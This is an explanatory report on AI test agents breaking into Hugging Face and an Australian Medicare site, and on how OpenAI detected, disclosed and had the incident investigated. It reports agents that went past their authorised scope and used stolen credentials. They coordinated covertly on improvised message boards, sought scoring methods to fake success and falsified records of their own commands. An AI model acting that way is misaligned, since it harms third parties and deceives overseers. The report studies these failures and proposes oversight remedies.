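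On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Staff preserved the files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they called Hugging Face, it recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI computer. Neither company could have made the connection so quickly alone, and OpenAI could not have made it at all if its staff had deleted the files.

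OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began. It had called the victim, Hugging Face, within about a day of the first alert, which is fast. But Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then, so OpenAI could explain the incident but not prevent any of it.

Stopping the model everywhere took longer. OpenAI began ending the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. A lab that can't list every place where a model is running can't be sure it has stopped the model.

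Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events because the log contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Labs could offer victims this access in the first call, when it is most useful.

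### Warnings that didn't reach the right people

OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or didn't act on:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
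- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board and probing the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt it and removed the access the agents had used. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

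OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The people with the authority to act therefore lacked evidence that other employees had. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped, OpenAI would have had two weeks to find the problem before the first break-in at Hugging Face.

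Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying activity. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, which makes it weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle behaviour nobody has seen before.

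Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but none alerted a person. A search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling someone what other agents were doing.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a separate one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

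METR and Redwood Research also corrected OpenAI's account of the models' motive. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models were looking for solutions to the test, but the two nonprofits found that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fake success. An AI system classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and judged that about 60% were mainly seeking the scoring method and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough, but they show why a lab should label its first public statement as preliminary, as OpenAI did.

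In September, journalists and a US senator questioned how independent the investigation had been. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms, let investigators see data from only one week and limited their access in other ways. Fortune (2026) made similar points on 7 September. The investigators' report largely confirms these claims, with some corrections.

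| Criticism | What the investigators reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set the terms | OpenAI chose the dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested |
| The data covered a single week | The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the records they read dated from 7 July or later |
| They had only a few days on site | They had six days. The plan was for two, and OpenAI invited them back twice |
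| OpenAI limited other access | They couldn't search OpenAI's systems or use the main model involved. OpenAI did supply more records when asked, and nine of its researchers answered questions |

OpenAI did restrict the scope of the investigation, as the press reported. Within that scope, the investigators saw no sign that the company had held back or edited records, and they praised its staff for being forthcoming. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

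OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

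The most serious restriction is that they weren't asked to examine how OpenAI detected the attack, how it investigated or whether its repairs would work. The attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July, was also out of scope. Their seven questions covered only which models took part, what instructions the models had, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and cooperation, and the influence of the benchmark. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of when its staff first noticed each warning, except where Hugging Face's account confirms it.

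That gap matters because of another episode Fortune described, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. Researchers who studied the traces concluded that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose it. The evidence is indirect, but an investigator with access to the company's internal messages could have determined what employees knew and whether the company chose not to disclose it.

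### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model gained access to an Australian government website connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The case was considered at a hearing in October.

The government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event on 18 June. OpenAI found the access in August, but without the exact day, the delays before and after the discovery can only be given as ranges. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice, depending on whether it found the access on 1 August, 31 August or a day in between. It then took between 40 and 10 days to tell the government, with a later discovery meaning a shorter wait.

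Even the second possibility is hard to defend. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what an old record meant and whose system it concerned, but it had called Hugging Face within about a day of an alert in July, before it fully understood what had happened. It also had a partnership with Australia on its cyber models by June, so it probably knew whom to call in Canberra.

Evidence can be lost if a lab takes too long to report an intrusion. Suppose an agency keeps records of visits to its website for 90 days. If the lab reports the intrusion after 84 days, the agency has less than a week to save the records of it. After that, the agency has to rely on the lab's account of what the model read or changed.

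### Where the time went

The table compares the two OpenAI cases with UK AISI's accident in July and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents with Irregular. Each cell shows the number of days after the first out-of-scope access.

| Case | First access | Discovery by the lab or tester | Notice to the victim or government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (9 days) | By Hugging Face on 16 July (5 days); by OpenAI on 21 July (10 days) |
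| Australian Medicare | 18 June | August (44 to 74 days) | 10 September (84 days) | By October |
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | 25 July | 28 July (3 days) | The institute is itself part of the government (3 days) | By 26 August (32 days at most) |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | January | August (at least 182 days) | Date unclear | September (at least 213 days) |

Most of the delay came from slow detection. Detection took eight of the nine days before OpenAI called Hugging Face, and between 52% and 88% of the wait in the Medicare case. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened these periods.

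The Hugging Face row makes OpenAI's detection look better than it was, because it starts with the break-in, and staff had already seen agents get past their limits in May. On 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. OpenAI's technical report described the credential use 92 days later.

Failure to notify outsiders matters most in the Medicare case, where it delayed notice by at least ten days. It would also explain the German wiki episode if the researchers are right about what OpenAI's employees knew. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery, while a firm deadline and a named person with the authority to call outsiders shorten the time from discovery to notification.

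### A notice period for testing agreements

The reporting laws set deadlines ranging from hours to 15 days, but only for incidents that meet their definitions of harm. A lab, a tester and a government could agree on stricter deadlines for reporting any out-of-scope access, even if it caused no damage.

| Task | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | 30 minutes | An alarm that staff can't dismiss |
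| Check the records of a high-risk test | 7 days | The activity recorded |
| Give first notice to the victim and both governments | 24 hours | The first evidence that a model touched an outside system |
| Warn other labs and testers | 24 hours | The first sign of a fault they may share |
| Publish a short account | 14 days | First notice, unless the victim is still exposed |
| Publish a full report | 60 days | First notice |

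These deadlines are demanding but realistic. The first matches OpenAI's new rule for pausing work, and OpenAI met the 24-hour deadline with Hugging Face. OpenAI published its full report 37 days after it called Hugging Face.

The seven-day check would make the largest difference. If it worked, a victim would hear within about eight days of an intrusion, even when no alarm had gone off. In the Medicare case, the Australian government would have heard by 26 June instead of on 10 September. The check can't catch everything, since Anthropic's first search of its old records missed the January incident, but it would provide a second chance to find intrusions that live monitoring didn't detect.

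A lab may need more than 24 hours to be sure what happened, so the first notice could be brief, giving the times, the addresses and accounts involved, a telephone number and a statement that the facts may change. Some notices will be false alarms that waste the recipient's time. But a security team can check a list of accounts in a few hours, while an intruder with a valid password can do damage for months.

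Labs also have legal reasons to hesitate. In the months after the attack, OpenAI faced letters from a coalition of US states, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit from California. Lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible. The agreement could specify that a first notice is not an admission of fault, but this would not bind prosecutors or other victims, so some of the risk would remain.

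The agreement also has to specify who calls the victim. When a tester runs the environment, the tester has the network records and the lab has the records of requests to the model, so each may assume the other will act. The simplest rule would be to require whoever finds the evidence to call the victim and tell the other party. If the victim is abroad, the caller should contact that country's cyber agency directly, because the lab's home government may take days to pass on a message.

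### What independent investigators need

Investigators first need a scope based on the evidence. A better investigation of the Hugging Face attack would have covered the period from the first warning in May until OpenAI had secured its systems after 19 July. The questions should have included who knew what and when, and when they told others. A lab can suggest questions, but it shouldn't be able to exclude its own conduct from the investigation.

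Investigators need complete records. On their first two visits, METR and Redwood Research worked with about 285 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before the third visit, the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, and OpenAI supplied a much broader one. They ended up with around 1,300 transcripts and substantially revised their report. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have seen just over a fifth of those transcripts.

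Investigators also need copies of the records that the agents could not have altered. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own commands, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much but could not rule it out. Labs can avoid this doubt by continuously sending records to storage that the models under test cannot reach.

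Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were meant to assess. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. Running another company's model on part of the records would provide a check, if the lab allowed that model on its premises.

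With access to the model, investigators could learn things that the records don't show. OpenAI had encrypted the research model and withdrawn it from use, which was sensible, but the investigators then couldn't test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. A lab could keep one sealed copy and let investigators run it under supervision in a closed simulation. Anthropic did something similar when it restarted its own models from points in the records of its incidents.

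Labs have a fair reason to keep the material on site. METR, an outside tester, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March 2026, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Investigators can work there and still be free to publish, with an outside arbiter to settle disputes over redactions.

None of this is likely to happen reliably while each lab decides whether to invite investigators. METR and Redwood Research had to consider whether a harsh report would discourage the next lab from inviting investigators. A government could remove that worry by requiring an investigation after any serious break-in by a model and choosing the investigators itself. The national board that House Republicans proposed in November could do this work if Congress creates it and gives it the power to demand records.
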